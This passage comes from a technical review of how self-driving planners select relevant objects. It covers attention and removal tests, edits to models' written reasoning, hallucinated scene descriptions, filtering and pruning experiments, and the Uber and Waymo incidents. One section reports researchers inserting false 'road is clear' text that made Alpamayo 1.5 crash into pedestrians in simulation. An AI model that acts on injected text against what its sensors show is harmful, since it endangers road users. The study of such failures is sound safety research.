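Last had the lowest recall and precision. Sum found more of the relevant objects than Rollout, but Rollout had fewer false positives because it favours objects that get high weights in layer after layer.

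Lusvarghi and Gozalvez ranked the objects by score and selected those above the first sharp drop. If the scores were 0.40, 0.36, 0.12 and 0.10, a rule that cut the list after the first score at least twice the next would select two objects. With a required ratio of 1.1, it would select only the first. The table gives the best recall for Sum, reached at a ratio of 1.1, and the best precision, reached at 2.0, though no single ratio achieved both.

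| Scene | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one object selected | Precision, two objects selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, single lane | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% | 25.8% |
| Straight, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
| Intersection, single lane | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
| Intersection, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% | 47.3% |

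On a straight single-lane road, attention weights almost always identified the relevant object, which was normally the vehicle ahead. But they also tended to identify that vehicle when it hardly affected the plan. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that PlanT 2.0 learned this from the rule-based driver it imitates, which adjusts its speed to the vehicle in front. At one intersection, the attention weights identified a car ahead that was already leaving and missed another that was crossing the ego vehicle's path.

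### How much the thresholds matter

The thresholds of 2.0 m/s and 1.5 m screen out changes caused only by the order of PlanT 2.0's inputs (section 2). Lusvarghi and Gozalvez chose values that 99% of those changes fell below.

The thresholds also exclude moderate effects. In the street scene from section 1, the ego vehicle needs to brake at only about 0.3 m/s² for the car ahead. PlanT 2.0 takes its speed from the planned positions just under a second ahead, and braking that gently until then would change the speed by about 0.2 m/s. This is below the 2 m/s threshold, so the car ahead would count as irrelevant and selecting it would count as a false alarm. The pedestrian would count as relevant, since stopping in 28 m requires braking at 3.5 m/s², which would lower the planned speed by about 3 m/s. Some of the false alarms on straight roads may therefore be vehicles that did slow the ego vehicle,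 but by less than 2 m/s. Lower thresholds would probably raise precision, although recall might fall because more objects would count as relevant.

The selection rule probably explains much of the low recall when two objects are relevant. At a ratio of 1.1, the rule stops at the first small drop in score, so it often selects just one object, which limits recall to 50% when two are relevant. The rule would achieve a recall of 48% if it nearly always selected one object and that object was nearly always relevant. The other relevant object may have been second in the ranking, so this result is stronger evidence against the selection rule than against the weights.

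A different comparison also suggests that the weights are imprecise. Even in scenes where attention identified every relevant object, its scores separated relevant from irrelevant objects much less clearly than removal scores did. In the scenes with the clearest separation, the ratio between the two groups' scores was about ten times larger for removal.

Removal also has limits. It can overlook objects that can replace one another (section 7), and it measures what the planner acts on, which isn't always what it should act on. Gerstenecker and colleagues changed a simulated construction site and found that PlanT 2.0 reacted to the cones but not to the warning sign. When they moved the site into the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. A removal test should correctly show that the planner responds to the cones in the other lane, even though that response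 is a mistake.

Attention weights may still help in simple scenes. On a single-lane road, a soft priority based on them would rarely neglect the vehicle that matters, and a false alarm would use only a little extra computation. But a rule that always selected the vehicle ahead might do nearly as well there, and on HOIST's human labels, ranking objects by distance beat ranking them by PlanT's attention (section 7). A hard filter is much harder to justify, because attention missed about one in seven relevant objects at intersections even when only one was present.

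### Editing the written reasoning

Written explanations are easier to understand than attention weights, but the car may not act on them. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that in some designs, the text and the trajectory come from the same visual information, and the trajectory doesn't explicitly depend on the text. A pedestrian in the image could then cause both the braking and the sentence about braking.

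In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026), researchers at KAIST in South Korea edited the reasoning of four VLAs and measured how each model's trajectory changed. They tested Orion, Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo 1.5 and AutoVLA, which chooses its trajectory from a fixed set of movements. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 driving events from Nvidia's PhysicalAI-AV dataset.

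Some edits changed the decision. For example, an instruction to move left around a truck on the right became an instruction to move right around a truck on the left. Other edits deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length. Since any change of wording can disturb a network a little, Manalu and colleagues subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording:

effect of an edit = shift in trajectory after the edit − shift after a rewording with the same meaning

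They then compared the effect with that of blanking the model's cameras, which moved the trajectories by an average of 2.4 to 3.3 m. The percentages below, calculated from their results, give each edit's effect as a share of that distance.

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
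| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| Orion, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% | 1% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

AutoVLA and Orion responded more to whether normal text was present than to the decision in it. Alpamayo 1.5 was the only model that responded clearly to all three changes of decision. Nvidia had given it extra training with reinforcement learning, which the released version of Alpamayo-R1 didn't have.

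Changing the written decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory by an average of 0.64 m and its end point by 2.1 m, about the width of a car. Manalu and colleagues emphasise that even the largest effect of a changed decision was only 19.5% of the effect of blanking the cameras, but that is an extreme comparison, and a fifth of that effect can matter on the road. A small effect isn't necessarily a fault, because a car should mostly follow its cameras when the text contradicts them. However, a small effect does mean that the text is a poor record of why the car moved as it did.

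Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's written explanation changed its trajectory no more than rewording the explanation did. The model apparently relied mostly on the images and the car's recent motion, but a wrong explanation could still make its trajectory worse.

The researchers also edited the images to remove objects that the model's reasoning had given as a cause. They removed 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA, along with visible traces such as shadows and reflections. In every case they examined, the new reasoning no longer treated the object as present. This is good evidence that the models take these objects from the image rather than inventing them. But the trajectory didn't always match the new reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's stated decision changed from moving right to moving left, but its trajectory stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues checked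 for such mismatches by eye and gave examples rather than a rate.

### When the car says left and goes right

Manalu and colleagues also compared the models' unedited reasoning with their trajectories. When the reasoning included a move left or right, they checked which side the trajectory ended on.

| Model and dataset | Trajectory ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
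| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

The two Alpamayo models did no better than chance, but this result may be misleading. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) shows how a bend in the road can distort this kind of comparison. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 generated an explanation that the car would move slightly left to avoid a rubbish bin. The trajectory ended 6.6 m to the right of the original heading because the road curved right, so a test based on the end point would count this as a contradiction. Within the lane, however, the trajectory moved left as described, from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it.

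Yu and colleagues took 100 of Alpamayo 1.5's explanations that they had already found accurate and sensible, and used the video and the shape of the road to judge whether the trajectory matched each one. It did in 74 cases. That is much better than 46%, but this sample also included decisions about speed and left out inaccurate explanations. A mismatch was a warning sign, since seven of the 26 trajectories that didn't match were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that did.

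A match between the text and the car's movement doesn't prove that the text caused the movement. AutoVLA nearly always went the way its text stated, but replacing its written decision with one from another scene hardly changed its trajectory. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left, which could produce both the text and the turn.

### Text that can cause a crash

According to Orion's developers, the model predicts a trajectory that follows its written reasoning (*ORION*, 2025). Nguyen and colleagues at Uber tested this by replacing the text while holding everything else fixed. As a check, they also reinserted each model's own text, which changed nothing.

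Orion's text agreed with its speed changes in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation, and more consistently than Alpamayo's did. But the meaning of the text had little effect on the car's planned movement. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted an explanation that had accompanied braking throughout another drive, it shortened the distance Orion planned to cover in three seconds by an average of 0.44 m. The same words shuffled into nonsense shortened the distance by 0.43 m, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 m.

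Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. On an empty simulated road, it slowed down when the text mentioned a pedestrian or a car ahead, and planned to go slightly further when the text told it to accelerate. With repeated false text about a car, it had travelled 20 m less than normal after 5.9 seconds.

False text could also keep Alpamayo 1.5 from stopping for a real hazard. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles on the road and repeatedly inserted text saying the road was clear. Without the false text, the model always stopped.

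| Real obstacle | Crashes with false text |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the centre of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

The false text had the most influence when the obstacle was least conspicuous. This is worrying for object selection because a model is also more likely to leave an inconspicuous obstacle out of its own description. Nguyen and colleagues point out that such an omission can cause a crash if the text controls the car, but text that doesn't control the car can't explain the car's behaviour.

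These effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads. Alpamayo learned from real driving but was tested on CARLA's simulated images, so its visual processing was likely weaker than usual. Manalu and colleagues found a smaller effect on real recordings, and Chembu and colleagues found no measurable effect on Alpamayo 1.5 when they inserted contradictory explanations. The studies used different images and inserted text differently, and it isn't yet clear which difference matters most.

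### Do models describe objects they can't see?

An explanation can also be wrong about the scene. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) introduced DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions about driving scenes. They tested 12 VLMs on clear images, 15 kinds of degraded images (such as those affected by fog or a failed camera), and completely black images.

On open-ended questions about what would happen next and what the car should do, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score with black images. On multiple-choice questions about what objects were doing, results varied widely:

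| Model | Clear images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |

People scored 93.3% with clear images, and guessing would give about 33%. The models could do well without seeing anything partly because many questions state which camera shows an object and where it is in the image. A model can guess that a car in the middle of the front camera's image is going straight ahead. Another language model graded the open-ended answers, and it could give a high score to a plausible answer unrelated to the scene. The unchanged scores are therefore evidence that the tests are weak, as well as that the models invent descriptions. A large drop in score, like Qwen2-VL-72B's, can be a good sign if the model has stopped describing what it can't see.

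Most models' answers rarely mentioned that an image was damaged unless the question did. When it did, some models answered that they couldn't tell what an object was doing, and accuracy usually fell. An engineer could have the system check the image quality first and include the result in the prompt.

The models in DriveBench date from 2024 or earlier, and general-purpose models have improved a lot since then, but the problem still appears in newer tests of driving models. Yu and colleagues judged 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's explanations and found 50 unreliable, 43 of them because they included something the images didn't support. One explanation was that the car was keeping its distance from a vehicle ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Explanations about staying in lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, and those about changing lanes in 16 of 42. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for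 variety, so these rates don't apply to ordinary driving.

In Nguyen and colleagues' simulated pedestrian scenes, Orion's text included invented objects 60% to 72% of the time, and the Alpamayo models' text did so 3% to 21% of the time. The texts also left out real objects. When a pedestrian was in the lane 10 to 20 m ahead, Orion's text included the pedestrian only 25% of the time, compared with 76% for Alpamayo 1.5. The car may still brake for an object that the text leaves out (section 5), but an engineer who used the text to identify critical objects would often get the wrong list.

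### Explanations that help without causing the action

Writing an explanation can improve a model's driving even if the explanation doesn't accurately describe how the model made its decision. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning "functional" if it improves performance and "faithful" if it reflects how the model chose its action. They compared Alpamayo's outputs in 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The trajectories often improved even when the explanations stayed the same or got worse.

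In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) found that Alpamayo-R1's trajectory error was 11.8% lower on average when the model wrote explanations than when it didn't. They suppressed the explanations by limiting the model to a single token of text, which also gave it fewer steps of computation before it planned, so the lower error may be due to the extra computation rather than the content of the explanations.

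They also found that explanations could warn of an unreliable plan. They added noise, fog or lighting changes to the images from 1,996 scenes and compared the new outputs with the originals. The planned points moved by roughly 0.5 m when the explanation stayed exactly the same and by roughly 2.7 m when it changed. A car could therefore slow down when its explanation suddenly changes, whether or not the text controls the trajectory.

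This signal depends on the explanation changing. If the model misses a pedestrian in both the clear and the foggy image, the explanation may stay the same, and the car would then get no warning.

Foutter and colleagues tried to train a planner to give more faithful explanations. During training, a second model checked whether the explanation matched the scene, whether each step followed from the last, and whether the trajectory carried out the stated decision. The trained planner responded 1.6 times as well as an existing one to edited images of rare situations. But Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that passing these checks doesn't prove that the explanation caused the action, because a model can choose its trajectory some other way and still write a consistent explanation. To find out whether the car is acting on a pedestrian, an engineer still has to change or remove the pedestrian and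 see what the car does.

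## What happens when a relevant object is missed?

A self-driving car can fail to respond to a relevant object for four reasons. The detector may not find the object. The system may not select an object that the detector found. It may select the object but record an attribute incorrectly, such as its speed. Or it may do all of this correctly but too late. The effect on the planner depends on which failure occurred and on whether the system uses a hard filter or a soft priority. The table uses the pedestrian in the street scene from section 1 as an example.

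| Failure | Under a hard filter | Under a soft priority |
|---|---|---|
| Not detected | The planner has no pedestrian to avoid | The same |
| Detected but not selected | The planner has no pedestrian to avoid | The planner has a rougher prediction of the pedestrian's movement |
| Selected with wrong attributes | The planner avoids the wrong place, or does nothing | The same, unless it also uses the original measurements |
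| Selected too late | The planner does nothing, then has to brake very hard | The planner may already have begun to slow down |

A soft priority mainly helps with the second and fourth failures. In the Waymo design from section 1, a low-ranked pedestrian still reaches the planner, and even a simple constant-speed prediction would show a collision in 2 seconds.

Wrong attributes are harder to notice than missed objects. If the system selects a moving pedestrian but records them as standing still, the planner has no basis for braking. A test that checks only whether the relevant objects were selected would still count this as a success, so recall can be perfect even when the car is about to hit someone.

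### One second late

With a reaction time of 0.5 s, the ego vehicle must brake at 4.7 m/s² to stop for the pedestrian 28 m ahead (section 6). Any delay in selecting the pedestrian adds to the reaction time:

required deceleration = 14² / (2 × (28 − 14 × (delay + 0.5)))

| Delay in selecting the pedestrian | Distance left when braking starts | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 m | 4.7 m/s² |
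| 0.25 s | 17.5 m | 5.6 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 14 m | 7.0 m/s² |
| 0.75 s | 10.5 m | 9.3 m/s² |
| 1 s | 7 m | 14 m/s² |

A delay of 1 s triples the required braking to 14 m/s² because the car covers two-thirds of the remaining distance before it starts to brake. Ordinary tyres can't provide that much braking. A car that braked at 9 m/s² after the delay would still be moving at 8.4 m/s (30 km/h) when it reached the pedestrian.

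Suppose instead that a soft priority gave the planner rough information about the pedestrian from the start, and the car slowed gently at 2 m/s² after the first half-second. By the time it had selected the pedestrian and reacted, it would be travelling at 12 m/s with 8 m left. It would then need to brake at 9 m/s² to stop in time, about the limit on a dry road.

Delays of this size accumulate easily. A system may wait for consistent results across several frames before it selects an object, or update low-priority objects less often. Alpamayo 1.5 takes 0.72 s to produce one output without acceleration (section 5), which is longer than the reaction time assumed here.

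### Driving with one visible vehicle

Researchers can measure how much a filter worsens driving by hiding the unselected objects and letting a car drive. Renz and colleagues did this in the CARLA simulator with the rule-based driver from section 8. A planner was used only to rank the surrounding vehicles, and the rule-based driver could see only the top-ranked one. The score is the driver's performance as a percentage of its performance when it checked every vehicle for a possible collision.

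| How the visible vehicle was chosen | Relative driving score |
|---|---|
| PlanT's attention weights | 96.8% |
| Removing each vehicle from PlanCNN's input | 82.8% |
| Nearest vehicle | 29.1% |

PlanCNN is a planner that receives the same objects in the form of an image. The two methods in the first two rows ranked vehicles for different planners, so the gap between those rows doesn't show that ranking by attention is better than ranking by removal.

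The low score for the nearest vehicle is more informative. The nearest vehicle may be pulling away while a slower one beyond it poses the danger, and when the car merges, the vehicle that matters may be approaching from behind. On HOIST's human labels, however, ranking by distance beat ranking by PlanT's attention (section 7). The tests differ in that HOIST scores a whole ranking against what people would watch out for, while this test depends only on which vehicle is ranked first.

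The test also suits a filter that keeps one vehicle, because the rule-based driver brakes for only one vehicle at a time and needs little more than that one correct choice. A planner that has to fit between two cars must account for both. The test covered only vehicles, and the scenarios may have been fairly easy. Gerstenecker and colleagues' PlanT 2.0 matched the rule-based driver on the same routes, but not on CARLA's newer and harder scenarios.

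Renz and colleagues also withheld other information from PlanT itself. Its driving score (explained in section 5) fell each time.

| PlanT's input | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Exact data on all vehicles within 30 m | 81 |
| No vehicles behind the car | 73 |
| No speeds | 72 |
| Vehicles found by a camera and lidar detector | 58 |

Removing the speeds lowered the score about as much as removing every vehicle behind the car, so a complete list with poor attributes can be as harmful as an incomplete one. Scores varied by 3 to 7 points between runs, so the two middle rows are too close to rank. The detector was also at a disadvantage because it covered only the front and 16 m to each side. Since leaving out vehicles behind the car lowered the score, CausalDriveBench's rule of automatically treating them as distractors is risky (section 2).

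### Are the identified risks enough to plan with?

In *RiskBench*, Kung, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on the simulated scenarios mentioned in sections 6 and 7. Their planner uses a top-down view of the road. They hid every object that a risk-identification method had not flagged and counted how often the planner crashed. In "interactive" scenes, the car has to yield to another road user, and in "obstacle" scenes it has to deal with something stationary, such as roadworks.

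| What the planner could see | Recall, interactive | Crashes, interactive | Recall, obstacle | Crashes, obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Only the true risk | 100% | 0.4% | 100% | 5.3% |
| Everything within 10 m | 69.1% | 6.2% | 88.5% | 26.4% |
| Objects flagged by DSA | 19.7% | 0.8% | 47.2% | 38.5% |
| Objects flagged by RRL | 15.4% | 1.2% | 19.0% | 54.3% |
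| Objects flagged by QCNet | 56.6% | 10.0% | 68.9% | 57.2% |
| Random choice | 50.0% | 7.7% | 50.3% | 48.1% |

DSA and RRL are networks that anticipate accidents from video. QCNet is the trajectory-prediction method from section 6.

Recall predicted crashes poorly. QCNet found the dangerous object in far more frames than DSA, yet the planner crashed more often when it used QCNet's selections, in both kinds of scene. Kung and colleagues explain that trajectory methods such as QCNet tended to flag a danger only when it was close, which left the planner too little time to react, especially to obstacles. The networks that used video flagged dangers earlier, though less steadily. Every frame counts equally toward recall, so ten correct frames just before a crash raise it more than five correct frames while the car could still stop.

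Unsteady selection is a separate problem. Kung and colleagues measured how often each method correctly identified the danger throughout the last second before the critical moment. QCNet did so in 50% of cases, RRL in 19% and DSA in 14%. Over the last three seconds, the figures fell to 19%, 5% and 4%. Simple smoothing over time considerably improved the planner's decisions.

When the planner could see only one object, it crashed in 5.3% of obstacle scenes even if that object was chosen perfectly, compared with none when it could see everything. This may be partly because a car pulling out around an obstacle also needs to know about other traffic. Kung and colleagues left out the scenarios that ended in a collision because their planner couldn't handle them, so the test provides little evidence about the most dangerous situations.

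### Filtering parts of the image

Hard filtering can also happen inside a vision-language-action model. The model divides each picture into image tokens (section 5), and engineers can prune, or discard, some of them to save computation. If pruning removes the tokens that show a pedestrian, the effect may be the same as not selecting the pedestrian.

FastDriveVLA, which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a small added network to choose which tokens to keep. According to the survey *Transformer-Based Autonomous Driving Models and Deployment-Oriented Compression*, this network learns by reconstructing images, similarly to networks that fill in the hidden parts of a picture. Its training sets foreground reconstruction against background reconstruction, so it tends to keep tokens that show vehicles, pedestrians and road signs.

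Foreground only approximates relevance. A parked van counts as foreground just as a pedestrian does, and it covers many more tokens. The background can also matter, because the road surface may show ice or flood water.

The pedestrian in the street scene would occupy very little of the image. Suppose a camera produces a picture of 1,600 by 900 pixels with a 70-degree field of view, and each token covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels. The picture then has about 1,800 tokens, and a person 28 m away covers about three. If the system discarded tokens at random, the chance of losing all three would be:

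| Share of tokens discarded | Chance of losing all three |
|---|---|
| 50% | 13% |
| 75% | 42% |
| 90% | 73% |

A trained pruner should do much better than chance. The image encoder also mixes information between neighbouring tokens, so the tokens that the system keeps may hold some information about the pedestrian. The calculation still shows why small, distant objects are the first at risk of being lost as pruning gets heavier.

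A car with several cameras must also decide how many tokens to keep from each view. *Prune2Drive* (2025) shows two ways this can go wrong. A method that ranks tokens by attention kept many near-duplicates from the rear camera, because it favoured tokens that came late in the sequence. Another method, which avoids similar tokens, spread its choices evenly over the cameras and missed important context in some views. Prune2Drive gives each camera its own quota and chooses varied tokens within it. But the quotas have to suit the situation, because a camera that usually matters little may be the only one showing a cyclist.

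When the pruning happens also matters. *Efficient Token Pruning for LLaDA-V* (2026) reports an experiment in which discarding tokens at the seventh layer of a general-purpose vision-language model made it describe things that weren't there. Waiting until the 15th layer kept the description close to the original and still cut computation by about 54%. By then, the remaining tokens had absorbed more of the information in the discarded ones. For driving, this suggests pruning late, though an accurate description doesn't guarantee a safe plan.

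### What an average can hide

Suppose engineers compare a pruned model with the original on 10,000 recorded moments, and the original's average trajectory error is 0.400 m. In ten of those moments, the pruned model misses a pedestrian and plans to continue at full speed. In the street scene, that mistake moves the plan by an average of 6.9 m (section 7). Ten such errors raise the average error by only 7 mm, to 0.407 m. A slight improvement on empty roads could outweigh that increase and make the pruned model look better.

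Recall has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show how the misses are distributed. A recall of 90% could mean that the system loses every pedestrian for one frame in ten, which tracking can usually bridge, or that it misses one pedestrian in ten entirely. Engineers can tell the two apart by counting whole encounters instead of frames and recording the longest gap in each.

Showing that misses are rare also requires large tests. If a system selects all 300 pedestrians in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1%, because a system with that rate would select all 300 about 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is no higher than one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. Successive frames of the same pedestrian don't count as independent.

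### Weighting a miss by its consequence

Ordinary recall treats all missed objects as equal. A simple alternative gives each relevant object a weight:

weighted recall = total weight of the selected relevant objects / total weight of all relevant objects

If the weight is the required deceleration from section 6, the car ahead has a weight of 0.3 and the pedestrian 4.7. A system that selects only one of the two has an ordinary recall of 50% either way, but its weighted recall is 94% if it selects the pedestrian and 6% if it selects the car. The worst-case method of Mori and colleagues (section 2) leads to a cruder version, which gives a weight of 1 to objects that could cause a collision and 0 to all others.

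Choosing how to weight objects involves a judgement about safety. For example, if they are weighted by required deceleration, a system could score well by finding the most urgent objects while missing all those that might become urgent.

Planner-based metrics avoid choosing weights by hand. Kung and colleagues describe an early one, by Philion and colleagues in 2020, which uses a planner trained on nuScenes to judge a detector by its effect on the planned trajectory. Missing a parked car behind a fence should then cost nothing. Kung and colleagues' own version, the Influenced Ratio, compares how close the car comes to the true danger with and without the filter:

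Influenced Ratio = |D_full − D_filtered| / D_full

D_full is the closest distance when the planner sees everything, and D_filtered is the closest distance when it sees only the flagged objects. If the filter cut the distance from 4 m to 1 m, the ratio would be 0.75. But the formula ignores the direction of the change, so a car that stayed 4 m away instead of 2 m would score 1, the same as a car that crashed. The crash rate was more useful than the ratio. In the interactive scenes, the 10 m rule and DSA both had a ratio of 0.01, but the planner crashed in 6.2% of scenes with one and 0.8% with the other.

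Another metric from Kung and colleagues penalises mistakes more as the danger approaches:

Progressive Increasing Cost = −Σ e^−(T − t) × log(F1 at frame t)

An F1 of 0.5 in the last frame, T, adds 0.69 to the penalty, but the same F1 five frames earlier adds only 0.005. At ten frames a second, almost the entire penalty would depend on the last half-second, when it is too late for a car at 14 m/s to stop. A metric for object selection should instead give the most weight to the last moment when braking could still prevent the crash.

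All planner-based metrics also share the planner's blind spots (section 7). Reporting crashes separately for each type of road user would make these blind spots easier to notice.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was travelling at about 20 m/s (44 mph). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash describes in detail how the system processed the pedestrian.

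| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
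| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but got her attributes wrong. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions, and with them the evidence that Herzberg was moving steadily sideways into the SUV's path. It also treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them as obstacles unless they were directly in the way, which amounted to a hard filter.

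The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB explains that the system wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it consistently classified the person as a pedestrian.

The system responded late because it had given the object the wrong attributes. At 3.9 s before impact, the SUV was 74 m away. With a reaction time of 0.5 s, braking at about 3.1 m/s² would have stopped it. When the system recognised the emergency 1.2 s before impact, the SUV had about 22 m left and needed to brake at roughly 8.4 m/s² with no delay. Tempe police estimated that the SUV could brake at an average of 9.0 m/s² on that road, but Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². Uber had also limited how fast the braking could increase to 5 m/s² per second, so reaching even 7 m/s² would have taken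 1.4 s.

Uber's design then added another delay. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the human operator to act. Uber had introduced this pause because it was worried about false alarms. If the maximum permitted braking still couldn't prevent the collision after the pause, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

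The operator was looking down for most of the six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before impact. Volvo's emergency braking was off because Uber disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving. Better object selection alone would not have fixed everything that went wrong.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as permitted even when a collision is unavoidable. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

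### Waymo's school-bus recall

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta did not stay stopped for such a bus. According to NHTSA (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and passed close to students getting off.

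Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles that December. It explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the cars had a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. An August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

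Waymo's cars had detected the bus and begun to respond to it, so the fault occurred after detection and object selection. The prediction system misinterpreted the situation, and the decision rules then prioritized clearing the path over staying stopped. Waymo changed that priority and finished updating the fleet on November 17, 2025. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

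On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the violations that continued after it. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

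The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months and the period after the update was much longer. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 25 in the next ten, most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen by three-quarters. NHTSA has kept the total count confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. Even a large reduction may not be enough, because the rule exists to protect children.

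At least one later incident had a different immediate cause, a person's wrong answer about an object the car had correctly picked out. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). No one was hit. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

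### Other cases from 2026

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA (2026) reported that the child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. The situation resembles the example in section 2 of the child behind the parked van. The account doesn't establish whether any stage of the software failed.

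Waymo's May 2026 recall involved a hazard that the car had detected. On faster roads, the car might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car would have passed a test of detection or selection alone.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because their software might let a car enter a closed-off work area on a freeway (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). Waymo had already restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes. The software update began on June 16, according to NHTSA (2026), and Waymo began to resume freeway service on June 25. Any of the four failures could cause this behaviour. A car might not detect the cones, might discard them as unimportant, might misjudge which lane they close, or might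 recognise the closure only after the last safe place to change lanes.

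## How can a system guard against a missed object?

A system can keep every detected object in later processing, select more objects, check its path without relying on the selection, or leave enough room to stop if something appears. Each safeguard catches only some of the failures in section 9.

| Safeguard | Object not detected | Detected but not selected | Selected with wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
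| Soft priority | No | Yes | Only if the planner keeps the original measurements |
| Low cutoff for selection | No | Often | No |
| Collision check over all occupied space | Yes, if a sensor registers something there | Yes | Catches a wrong class, but not a wrong speed |
| Caution near hidden areas | Yes, if the system knows the area is hidden | No | No |
| Safety distance to every detected object | No | Yes | Allows for sudden braking, but not for a wrong position |

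### Soft priorities and low cutoffs

A soft priority gives less protection if the system rarely updates low-ranked objects. At 14 m/s, the ego vehicle covers 7 m between updates half a second apart.

An engineer who needs a hard filter can base the cutoff on the cost of each kind of mistake:

cutoff = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a relevant object is 99 times as bad as keeping an irrelevant one, the system should keep any object with at least a 1% probability of being relevant. This rule requires real probabilities, but many importance scores are not, though conformal methods such as risk tubes (section 6) can help calibrate them. Even with a low cutoff, the system will drop an object that scored almost zero.

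### Checking all occupied space

A system can run a separate collision check that ignores an object's class and importance. The check divides the space around the car into small cells and uses sensor data to mark each one as occupied, free or unknown. If the planned path crosses an occupied cell, the car brakes or plans a new path. The check covers debris that the detector has no category for and pedestrians whom the selection step dropped.

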